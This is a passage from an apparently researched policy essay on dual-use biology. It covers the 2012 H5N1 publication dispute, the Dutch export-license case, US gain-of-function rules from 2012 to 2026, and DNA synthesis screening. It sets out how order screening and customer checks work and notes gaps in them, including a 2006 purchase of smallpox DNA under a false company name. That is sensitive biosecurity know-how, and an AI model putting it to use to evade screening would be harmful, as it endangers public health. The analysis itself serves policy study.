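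On February 16 and 17 the WHO held a meeting in Geneva for 22 invited participants, some of them directly involved in the research. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". They preferred full publication on public health grounds, once experts had reviewed the safety and security questions and the work had been explained to the public. *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota, reported two dissenters on publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the research. Dutch ministers pointed out in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a series of letters to parliament, that no experts on security or weapons proliferation had attended. The Geneva group was therefore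 better qualified to judge the benefits of publication than the danger.

The American board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. It also heard new evidence about the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications.

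The majority gave its reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It judged that the papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Fouchier's virus could spread that way between ferrets, but it had killed only animals the researchers infected directly. The majority also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines, and it worried that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States seemed to be hiding useful results.

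The six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper thought it would immediately help an attacker. In their reading, the altered virus spread between ferrets and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits of publishing. The virus might evolve differently in nature, so a list of laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread.

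These people had read the same manuscript and heard the same briefing, but they disagreed about both what the virus could do and how much risk to accept. The board later conceded that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments". Richards reported in *Flu Review Criticized* that Michael Osterholm, a board member, had written to NIH on April 12 to criticize the process behind the reversal.

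NIH's director and the health secretary accepted the new recommendation on April 20. Kawaoka's paper appeared online in early May, according to *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017). *Science* published Fouchier's paper on June 22.

### Why redaction failed

Redaction depended on a system for giving the missing details to people who needed them, and nobody managed to build one. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that the government had at first led members to believe this would be possible. By March, officials were telling them that legal and security obstacles ruled it out. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), a local station's copy of the NPR story, calls this a big reason for the reversal. The majority's findings put more emphasis on its lower estimate of the danger, but they also say such a system was critically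 needed, and the minority agreed.

The Geneva participants had noted that someone would have to decide who qualified for access, run the system, send the material securely to laboratories and health agencies around the world, and keep the recipients from passing it on. The group saw no realistic way to arrange this in the time available, though it thought future cases might need such a system.

US law offered little between full publication and full secrecy. A 1985 presidential directive keeps the results of fundamental research open and makes classification the way to restrict them in the rare cases that need it. In November 2012 the board still described the choice as "binary". Classification would have suited these papers poorly. It would probably have kept the results from the foreign health officials they were supposed to help, and it is doubtful that the United States could have imposed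 it on a Dutch hospital's laboratory, even one with American funding.

The secret was also no longer well kept. Fouchier had described his first results to the audience in Malta. Editors, peer reviewers, the board's members and the Geneva participants had all seen one or both papers. Some people in Geneva also said that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts without much difficulty, because the methods were not new. If they were right, redaction would mainly have hindered less skilled readers, which might still have been useful because those readers could not have done the original research themselves.

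Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) add in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because a public argument over whether to release a result draws attention to it and reveals to attackers which approaches experts fear most. *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article had also drawn attention after the government sued.

The redaction plan was meant to let selected people see the details, but agreeing to it also made the papers legally harder to show to anyone abroad. Export controls normally exempt basic research. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, told NPR that the exemption lasts only while researchers share their results freely. Once both groups had reluctantly accepted limits on distribution, American and Dutch export controls applied to their papers. Foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the new drafts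 only under special licenses, on paper copies they had to return.

### The Dutch export license

After the American reversal, the Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his manuscript to *Science*. EU rules require a license to export certain pathogens or detailed information on how to develop or produce them, and on April 19 the government told parliament that the manuscript contained such information. It had already issued one license, with strict conditions, so that a small group of health experts could discuss the work in Geneva.

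The Dutch government was the first in Europe to require an export license before a scientist could submit a paper to a foreign journal. According to a 2015 presentation published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the government saw the license as the only instrument available. Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication outright but had no law that let them do it, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

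Fouchier and his lawyers argued that his work was basic research and therefore exempt from export licensing. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that he thought this was inconsistent, because Fouchier had elsewhere presented the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. At one point Fouchier planned to publish without a license. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported a ministry spokeswoman's warning that he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. Fouchier then applied for a license under protest.

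The government granted the license on April 27, a week after the American decision. In his letter to parliament, the responsible state secretary, Bleker (2012), cited only the board's favorable advice and the US government's acceptance of it. Both reasons were American, although the ministry had insisted that it would decide for itself.

Fouchier told NPR that once he submitted his revised paper, *Science* would have a First Amendment right to publish it, and that the Dutch government wanted to use export control to prevent this. That is a good reason to act before a paper leaves the country, but the license controlled only a revision, since *Science* had received the original manuscript in 2011 and the American board had read it. The license also delayed publication only briefly. Fouchier's paper came out about seven weeks after Kawaoka's, and some of that time may have gone into the clarifications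 the board had requested.

The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the license requirement in court as a matter of principle. On September 20, 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to impose it. Van der Bruggen, who read the judgment, said it relied partly on a UN Security Council resolution against the spread of weapons. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would need permits in future.

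An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015 (on June 22 according to UNODA's presentation, July 15 according to Arms Control Law). It reasoned that Erasmus had received the license it applied for, so there was nothing to appeal and the lower court should never have heard the case. The judges did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a license for a paper. As with *The Progressive* and Bernstein, the litigation ended without a lasting higher-court ruling on the main question.

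Van der Bruggen believed most people involved still considered a license necessary. A scientist who wanted to test the rule would have to sue either before applying for a license or after being refused one. He was less sure what the rule covered. A paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no license, he thought, but it could reach readers worldwide within minutes of going online. He also thought requiring a license for emails or a conference talk sounded a bit ridiculous. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details, though he had already announced his first results in Malta.

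### The toxin sequence of 2013

Researchers did manage to withhold a dangerous detail in 2013, when a group identified what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria produce. Antitoxins for the seven known types did not seem to neutralize it. Lewis and colleagues report that the group asked to publish its findings without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. The journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an effective antitoxin.

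Withholding the toxin's sequence was easier than redacting the flu papers for several reasons. The researchers proposed it themselves, so no government had to persuade or compel them. The sequence was also a single item they could remove without weakening their main claim. A skilled virologist might have guessed the missing flu methods, but someone without the bacteria had no obvious way to guess the sequence. And while health agencies in many countries wanted the flu mutations for surveillance, fewer people urgently needed the toxin's sequence, mainly laboratories that could test the toxin or develop a treatment.

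The journal's reason for secrecy would also expire once an antitoxin existed, and one already did. In 2016, other laboratories that had received strains of the bacteria reported that the toxin was a hybrid similar to two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it. The sequence eventually became public.

Sharing the strains was a small version of the controlled access that participants at the Geneva meeting had thought impractical for flu. It needed no international system because only a few laboratories were involved. But Lewis and colleagues think the secrecy severely restricted the number of groups able to work on countermeasures, and that too much caution can make a danger harder to assess. For this toxin they lean toward at least limited disclosure, because they consider it a possible weapon of terror but not a likely cause of a global catastrophe. Keim, who had opposed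 full publication of the flu papers at the Geneva meeting, wrote in a 2016 commentary that it was unethical to hold back competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons.

### Review after the result

Van der Bruggen traces the flu case to four or five years before the Malta conference, when Fouchier applied to NIH for money to find out whether H5N1 could mutate to spread through the air. Anyone who read that application could have asked what would happen if the answer was yes. Fouchier's laboratory upgraded its safety level for the project, and officials from two countries inspected it. Van der Bruggen knew of no rule that Fouchier had broken. But the rules he worked under covered how to do the research safely, and the dispute began when he wanted to publish it.

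In September 2012 the Dutch government admitted that it had no policy for handling dual-use research from application to publication. The American board had been saying for some time that reviewers should identify these problems early. While a project is still being planned, a researcher can choose a safer way to answer the same question, or a funder can decline to pay for it. By late 2011 neither was possible. The viruses existed, the papers were ready, and scientists depend on publication for their careers.

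Early review would not have caught everything. Fouchier's team was surprised that the experiment worked, and van der Bruggen pointed out that good science often produces unexpected results. He had helped develop the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences' advice that researchers consider misuse when they applied for funding and again as the work proceeded. According to the Dutch government's later summary, the Academy argued that repeated assessment would keep the first full review of a project from being left until publication. The Academy also wanted a permanent commission to advise scientists, but in October 2014 the government decided that its existing offices had enough expertise.

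Asking scientists to be more aware of misuse might not have been enough either. Fouchier had served on the advisory board for a 2007 Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, and van der Bruggen says Fouchier used it when he began the H5N1 project. The code encouraged researchers to think about misuse but did not specify which experiments to avoid, and Fouchier considered his plans compatible with it.

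An AI company that reviews a model only before release is in a similar position to the board in 2011 because, as METR argued, the model can do harm before it is released. The nearest equivalent to reviewing Fouchier's grant application would be reviewing the decision to train the model, then checking the model again as its abilities become clear. A company has one advantage over the flu researchers, because it can keep a model private and still profit from using it.

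On March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second meeting, the US government published a policy of regularly reviewing federally funded research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including work in progress.

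## US oversight of dual-use biological research, 2012 to 2026

The March 2012 policy drew on a list of experiments in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in 2004 by a National Research Council committee. It is usually known as the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report described seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that scientists should discuss with reviewers before starting: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it can infect, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon.

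At least two of the seven describe what Fouchier and Kawaoka later did with bird flu. But for eight years after the report, no government-wide policy required anybody to check research proposals against the list.

### The policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024

The 2012 policy gave that job to the agencies that fund research. They had to review their projects for work that involved any of 15 pathogens and toxins and might have one of seven effects adapted from Fink's list. If a project qualified as dual-use research of concern, the agency and the scientists had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, credit the NSABB, the board that reviewed the bird flu papers, with helping to establish the term.

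In February 2013, a month after flu researchers ended their pause, the government issued conditions for funding H5N1 experiments and a draft policy for universities. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported on both at the time. The final policy, issued in September 2014, required universities and other research institutions to set up their own committees to identify risky projects. It kept the list of 15 agents and toxins, which did not include the SARS virus.

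A month later the government paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new funding rules. These required an HHS panel to review any proposal likely to produce an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a very contagious and virulent human pathogen that researchers had made more contagious or virulent. Klotz and Koblentz, members of a scientists' group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought the rules' principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

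COVID-19 exposed a weakness in this definition, because a virus that kills only a small fraction of the people it infects can still cause a global disaster. In 2022 the NSABB proposed reviewing work on pathogens without a high fatality rate, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022) in *The New York Times*. Its members also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

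In May 2024 the White House merged the earlier rules into one policy and extended them to more pathogens. Institutions and funding agencies would review one category of research, and a department-level panel would also review a second, riskier category. The final rules were still narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a University of Nebraska Medical Center reprint from *Science*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had argued for tighter controls since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

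### How the earlier rules performed

The 2017 panel had reviewed only three projects by January 2023. The first two were bird flu proposals from Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the panel approved both. HHS did not publish the reviewers' names or their reasoning.

That month the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the rules behind the panel. Funding agencies had to refer a proposal if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had given them no standard for applying that phrase. Agencies could interpret it differently, and HHS could not be sure it was receiving every proposal it should.

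The total of three projects in five years is therefore hard to interpret. Experiments this dangerous may be rare. But the panel saw only what the agencies sent it, and an agency unsure of the threshold could easily have funded a project the panel would have wanted to review. Nobody outside the government could check, because the proposals that agencies did not refer were not public either.

In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to a two-day workshop in Reno to discuss how they would apply the 2024 policy. Most supported its aims but found the text long, repetitive and short of definitions. One said that the people responsible for it "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants expected that two universities could reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment under the same rules. They complained that the policy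 created administrative work without paying for it, and worried that risky research would move to places with weaker oversight, since the rules covered only federally funded work.

The participants were invited through professional networks and would have had to do the extra work themselves, so they may have been more critical of the policy than a random sample of institutions. Nobody found out whether practice would have cleared up the confusion, because President Trump's Executive Order 14292 ended the policy on May 5, 2025, one day before it was due to take effect.

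### The executive order and the paused projects

Executive Order 14292 changed the question from how to oversee dangerous research to whether the government should fund it. The order directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and to suspend such funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready. It gave them 120 days to write that policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

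In the meantime, NIH had to apply the order's definition directly. In May 2025, it told scientists in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would refuse new applications for this kind of research. In June, it began terminating and suspending existing projects. It gave grant holders less than two weeks, until June 30, to report work that met the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

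NIH eventually suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them and reported that an NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

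An NIH statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, helps explain how this happened. Staff at the agency's infectious disease institute had listed projects that might fall under the definition, then removed those they judged harmless. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. In the statement, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate.

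The paused projects were not sorted quickly, which weakened the case for pausing everything first. In September 2026, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that about 40 projects would remain paused, roughly half of them related to tuberculosis. It also said that some of the halted work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. Judging by the known cases, a definition written with pandemics in mind had mostly stopped other research.

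### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement policy carries the date July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. In 12 pages, the United States Government (2026) set out its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by a test with two parts. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

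1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting the body's immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to the agent;
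7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote to the first outcome adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that make up ordinary life. Some scientists fear that these microbes could threaten nearly all living things.

The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but the government uses them differently. In 2012 they applied to 15 agents and led to a plan for managing the risk. They now apply to any biological agent, a term that covers microbes, toxins and other infectious material capable of harming people, animals, plants or the environment. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a change from a list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of the research.

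The policy sorts risky research into four categories:

| Category | What it covers | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, with potentially serious consequences for society | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Work that could potentially produce a listed outcome, with potentially serious consequences for society | Allowed if an independent body's review finds it is not in the first category |
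| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Work in a listed country, or abroad by a listed institution or person | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Work that could threaten health or security in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and the institution's oversight |

The first two rows differ in whether research poses a "substantial risk" of an outcome or only has the potential for it, and that difference matters a lot to an American laboratory. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not explain "substantial risk" in a similar way, so the meaning of the ban will depend on guidance and early decisions.

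The second part of the test is also uncertain. A study of how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug could easily produce the third outcome. Its eligibility for government funding then depends on whether the result could seriously harm public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Scientists can disagree about this, as the NSABB's members did over Fouchier's paper.

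The policy is also unclear about how benefits count. Its opening section says some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition tells reviewers to weigh the possible contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the possible harm. The footnote has no obvious purpose unless benefits count in deciding whether research meets the definition, but if they do, a useful enough experiment might never meet it.

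### Attestation, review and audit

Before applying for federal money, a life scientist must decide whether the proposed work is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the scientist's institution certifies every application as accurate and truthful.

A scientist who thinks the work may qualify must involve the institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the proposal goes to the agency. If the agency is considering funding the work, they must add a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must describe how the scientist will change the experiment to keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research, and specify safeguards, such as cybersecurity, limits on laboratory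 access, and telling a journal about the risks before submitting a paper.

These plans seem meant for redesigning experiments, since under the policy's definition a plan may not be used to allow dangerous *or potentially dangerous* research. Read literally, this definition would rule out the work in the second row of the table. The policy allows that work after review, though, and agencies will presumably follow the table.

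The agency passes the file to one independent third-party review body for the whole government. Its members must include experts in fields such as microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence and defense agencies can give it information. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the file, "to the extent practicable", and within 30 days if the work is urgent because of a declared emergency or national security. The funding agency then makes its decision.

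"Independent" seems to mean independent of the agency that wants to fund the research, because the funding agencies set up the body and some of its members will be officials. Still, the body addresses some of the criticism of the 2017 panel. The government must provide the members' names, and the body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, though it can leave out sensitive details.

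The review body can also check proposals that scientists did not flag. Each year it may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, the statements that a project does not involve this kind of research. This addresses the weakness that the Government Accountability Office found, since the 2017 panel could not see what agencies had failed to send. But the policy does not require the body to audit any attestations, and auditing the full 25% could mean thousands of files a year, because every life scientist who seeks federal money files one.

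Gillum and colleagues cite earlier research which found that senior scientists with high standing at their institutions often resist safety requirements. A system that begins with scientists judging their own experiments therefore probably needs a credible chance that auditors will check those judgments.

Once the work begins, the scientist must keep evaluating it, and the institution's committee must review projects that went through the independent body. These reviews take place at least once a year. If an experiment turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency, the committee and the institution's designated official within 24 hours.

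A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. These penalties apply both to deliberately false attestations and to a "failure to recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody had anticipated, so a laboratory might lose its funding over an honest mistake. Institutions must also agree in their contracts that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover up to three times its losses from someone who knowingly obtained money by false statements.

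### Information as a harm, and the exemption for computers

The policy defines significant negative societal consequences to include any event with substantial harmful effects on a critical system, "which could include an information hazard". It does not define "information hazard", but in Bostrom's sense the term would cover the spread of true information that helps someone do harm.

An experiment can therefore fall under the ban even if the laboratory is perfectly secure. Suppose a team makes a virus more transmissible and never lets it out, but its published results would help others make the same virus. Good containment would be a strong argument for allowing the work if the rule covered only accidents, but this policy also counts the risk from publication, provided the research involves one of the seven outcomes.

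The Atomic Energy Act concentrates on whom people may tell about Restricted Data and does not forbid anyone to create it. The 2026 policy does almost the reverse. The government refuses to fund certain experiments, but the policy has few binding rules on publishing the results if someone does them anyway. It suggests that journals "could consider" stricter review for risky manuscripts, and tells institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. Refusing a grant doesn't stop anyone from speaking, so it avoids most of the problems of prior restraint.

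The ban does not cover purely computational research unless the work involves one of the foreign entities of concern. Scientists may develop models and software, or use them to design new forms of biological agents, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. A computational biologist who wants a federal grant still has to file an attestation, because bioinformatics counts as life-science research, but can normally answer no.

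This exemption fits awkwardly with the concern about information hazards. The policy permits researchers to produce a computer file describing a new pathogen, which is a clear example of dangerous information, but may ban them from making the pathogen in a secure laboratory, partly because of the information that would result. The policy does not explain the difference. The reasoning may have been that a design is harmless until someone builds it, and that building it takes materials and laboratory skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge supports this to some extent. But the exemption then relies on controls at the building stage, such as the screening of DNA orders, to stop people who never apply for a grant.

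Officials had another reason to be cautious about regulating software. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. But the administration's AI Action Plan had warned in 2025 that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. For now, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy gives the group no power to review or stop anything.

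### Research without federal money

The duties come with federal funding, but some of them extend to privately funded research at the same institution. A university that receives federal life-science money must evaluate all its life-science research against the policy's definitions and report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that other funders support. The government will therefore learn about some privately funded projects that it can't prohibit under this policy.

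A company that takes no federal money has no such obligations. The policy "strongly encourages" it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that not doing so might later affect its eligibility for federal grants and contracts. That warning could worry a biotechnology firm that hopes for government business, but it would matter little to a company with enough private money.

The government acknowledges this limit in the policy's first footnote, which states that stopping all such research by US entities would require "additional statutory action". A working group will consider laws and regulations for private research. Senator Rand Paul has introduced bills several times to create an independent system for overseeing this research that would not depend on a president's order, according to the Washington Examiner.

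The ban usually wouldn't cover an AI company that trains a model on biological data, both because the work is computational and because it is privately funded. If a federally funded university wanted to make a biological agent that the model had designed, the policy would apply to the university but not to the company that produced the design and might have produced many others. The policy's 24-hour notice and random audits are stricter in some ways than California's requirements for internal use of AI, but they apply only to those who have sought federal funding, which most AI companies have not.

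One reason oversight relies on funding is that the government can attach conditions to its own grants without passing a law, and can revise them more quickly than a statute. Wolinetz (2024) argued in testimony to a Senate committee that oversight needs flexible instruments because science usually moves faster than policy. The disadvantage is that the rules can change abruptly, as in May 2025, when one executive order cancelled a policy that institutions had spent a year preparing to follow.

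### Implementation so far

The independent review body was due by October 18, 2026, 90 days after July 20. Agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions and publish lists of foreign entities of concern. Universities and other institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their committees and train their researchers.

It is unclear whether the government met the first two deadlines. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that the paused projects could move forward once both the guidance and the review body existed. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still described those projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. The guidance was due the next day, so it may have appeared on time. But the government does not seem to have publicly announced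 the review body when it was due in October, and until that body starts work, nobody can get a potentially dangerous project approved in the ordinary way.

Even people who support the ban have reason to object to the delay. Each paused project should either resume or end, depending on whether the body would approve it, but the scientists have been waiting since 2025 to find out which.

### Scientists' views of the 2026 policy

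NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the policy in *The Wall Street Journal*, arguing that some research is too risky to pursue and that scientists, institutions and funders should all be accountable for identifying it. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, argues in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that one clear standard has replaced several complex and subjective policies. It also says the government does not intend to impede basic research or its publication.

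Lipsitch was less sure about the clarity. He had given the 2024 policy an A minus, but in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) he said the new one could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". His doubts carry particular weight because he has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, saying she thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The paused tuberculosis projects are evidence that broad wording can have that effect, but they do not show that anyone intended it, and the government denies any such intent.

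The American Society for Microbiology objected mainly to the ban. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting work that might help detect or treat disease. But he welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards.

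People who work in infection control were divided too. Two people quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) opposed the change. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, thought that ending this research would weaken defenses against new diseases. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. The auditors reported in 2023 that agencies had no common standard for deciding which proposals needed a second look, which answers Doran's question fairly well. That finding does little to address Salehi's objection, because a better review process was possible without a ban.

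Much of this disagreement, which Gillum and colleagues summarize, is about whether scientists can learn what they need to know in safer ways. Lipsitch and a colleague argued in 2014 that less hazardous substitutes could provide many of the benefits claimed for gain-of-function research. Virologists reply that substitutes often differ from the real virus in the respects that matter most, such as how well they infect a host or survive outside one. The 2026 policy assumes that scientists can often redesign an experiment to remove the danger and still learn something useful. That is probably true for some questions, but experiments on a safer virus may not show whether a particular virus could evolve to spread between people.

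## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The 2026 research policy begins to apply when a laboratory makes a biological agent. This usually takes DNA, which many laboratories buy. A customer uploads a sequence to a supplier's website, and the supplier builds the molecule chemically and ships it. Screening means the supplier first checks the order and the customer.

The case for checking orders is that many dangerous sequences are already public. Scientists worked out the genetic sequence of poliovirus in 1981. In 2002 a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made the virus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, note that the result changed the policy debate, although it did not surprise specialists. By then the sequence had been available for two decades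 and no government could have recalled it, but governments could still oversee the sale of DNA. In 2006 the NSABB, the board that later reviewed the bird flu papers, recommended concentrating on the point where a customer orders a sequence and a company makes it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still consider this the key point for intercepting misuse.

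Refusing an order, like refusing a grant, does not stop anyone from publishing, so screening raises few problems of prior restraint. But screening works only if people need a supplier, or a machine that somebody can control, to turn the information into something harmful. It is not obvious that AI models have a comparable step.

### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier has to run a "know your customer" check to establish whether the buyer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible reason for the order. Suppliers have done this in very different ways. In the early years, staff at Integrated DNA Technologies, a large American supplier, complained that the industry had no standard method and that the government offered no rules on it apart from export controls.

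Software then compares the order with known sequences of concern, the stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin. It checks the order in short sections, called windows, so that it can detect a dangerous stretch inside a long harmless sequence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), in its advice to suppliers on the 2024 federal rules, gives the window as 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. Under those rules, a section counted as a sequence of concern if its closest match was a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had the same sequence. Without that exception, the software would flag many harmless orders, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives.

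A match leads the supplier to investigate the order before deciding whether to refuse it. The software can measure resemblance but can't determine why a customer wants the DNA, and a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. So an expert on the supplier's staff looks at the match and, if it seems serious, asks the customer about the project. The supplier ships the DNA if the answers are satisfactory, and otherwise can refuse the order and report the customer to the authorities. Epstein and colleagues think companies find reporting difficult because customers expect confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property.

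The supplier should keep a record of each screening, whatever the outcome. Under the new federal policy of November 2026, suppliers must keep screening records and their exchanges with customers for at least eight years, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. If a dangerous order gets past the first check, investigators can use these records to trace it to the buyer.

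### The industry's voluntary standard

Companies began screening before any government asked them to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, a supplier near Seattle, agreed to test a program called Blackwatch that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. Many other suppliers screened inconsistently or not at all. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short, deliberately harmless piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London.

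That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices. They worked out with the FBI how to report a suspicious order, but the group depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Its founders had wanted to reduce misuse and to influence regulation before Congress passed a clumsy law. They had in mind a 2004 law that made it a crime to synthesize smallpox without authorization, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the related virus used in the smallpox vaccine, so a supplier could have helped commit a felony by filling an ordinary order.

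In 2009, the expense of human review led to what *Nature* called a "standards war". A group of German companies had drafted a code of conduct under which software compared each order with a public database of all known sequences and an expert examined the closest match. The price of DNA was falling, which left less money to pay the experts. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison with a fixed list of dangerous sequences and no human analysis. Their method was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics said it was worse than what many firms were already doing, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months.

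In November 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members screen both the sequence and the customer under a Harmonized Screening Protocol, which the consortium updated in 2017 and 2024. Mehta and Hopkins explain that the protocol sets common baselines for how close a match must be, when staff must escalate it and what records to keep. One purpose was to stop a buyer refused by one company from trying another.

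The outcome in 2009 is mildly encouraging for industry self-regulation. Competition pushed two large firms toward weaker screening, but criticism made them reverse course. This is little evidence about companies that never joined, which can skip the cost of screening and charge less.

### When the list of hazards is itself dangerous

A screener needs a list of what to look for. As long as the list covered only regulated pathogens, publishing it revealed little, because the government publishes the pathogens' names and scientists have published many of their genomes. In 2023 the US health department (HHS) recommended a broader definition of what to screen for. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, it includes every sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not the law regulates the organism it comes from.

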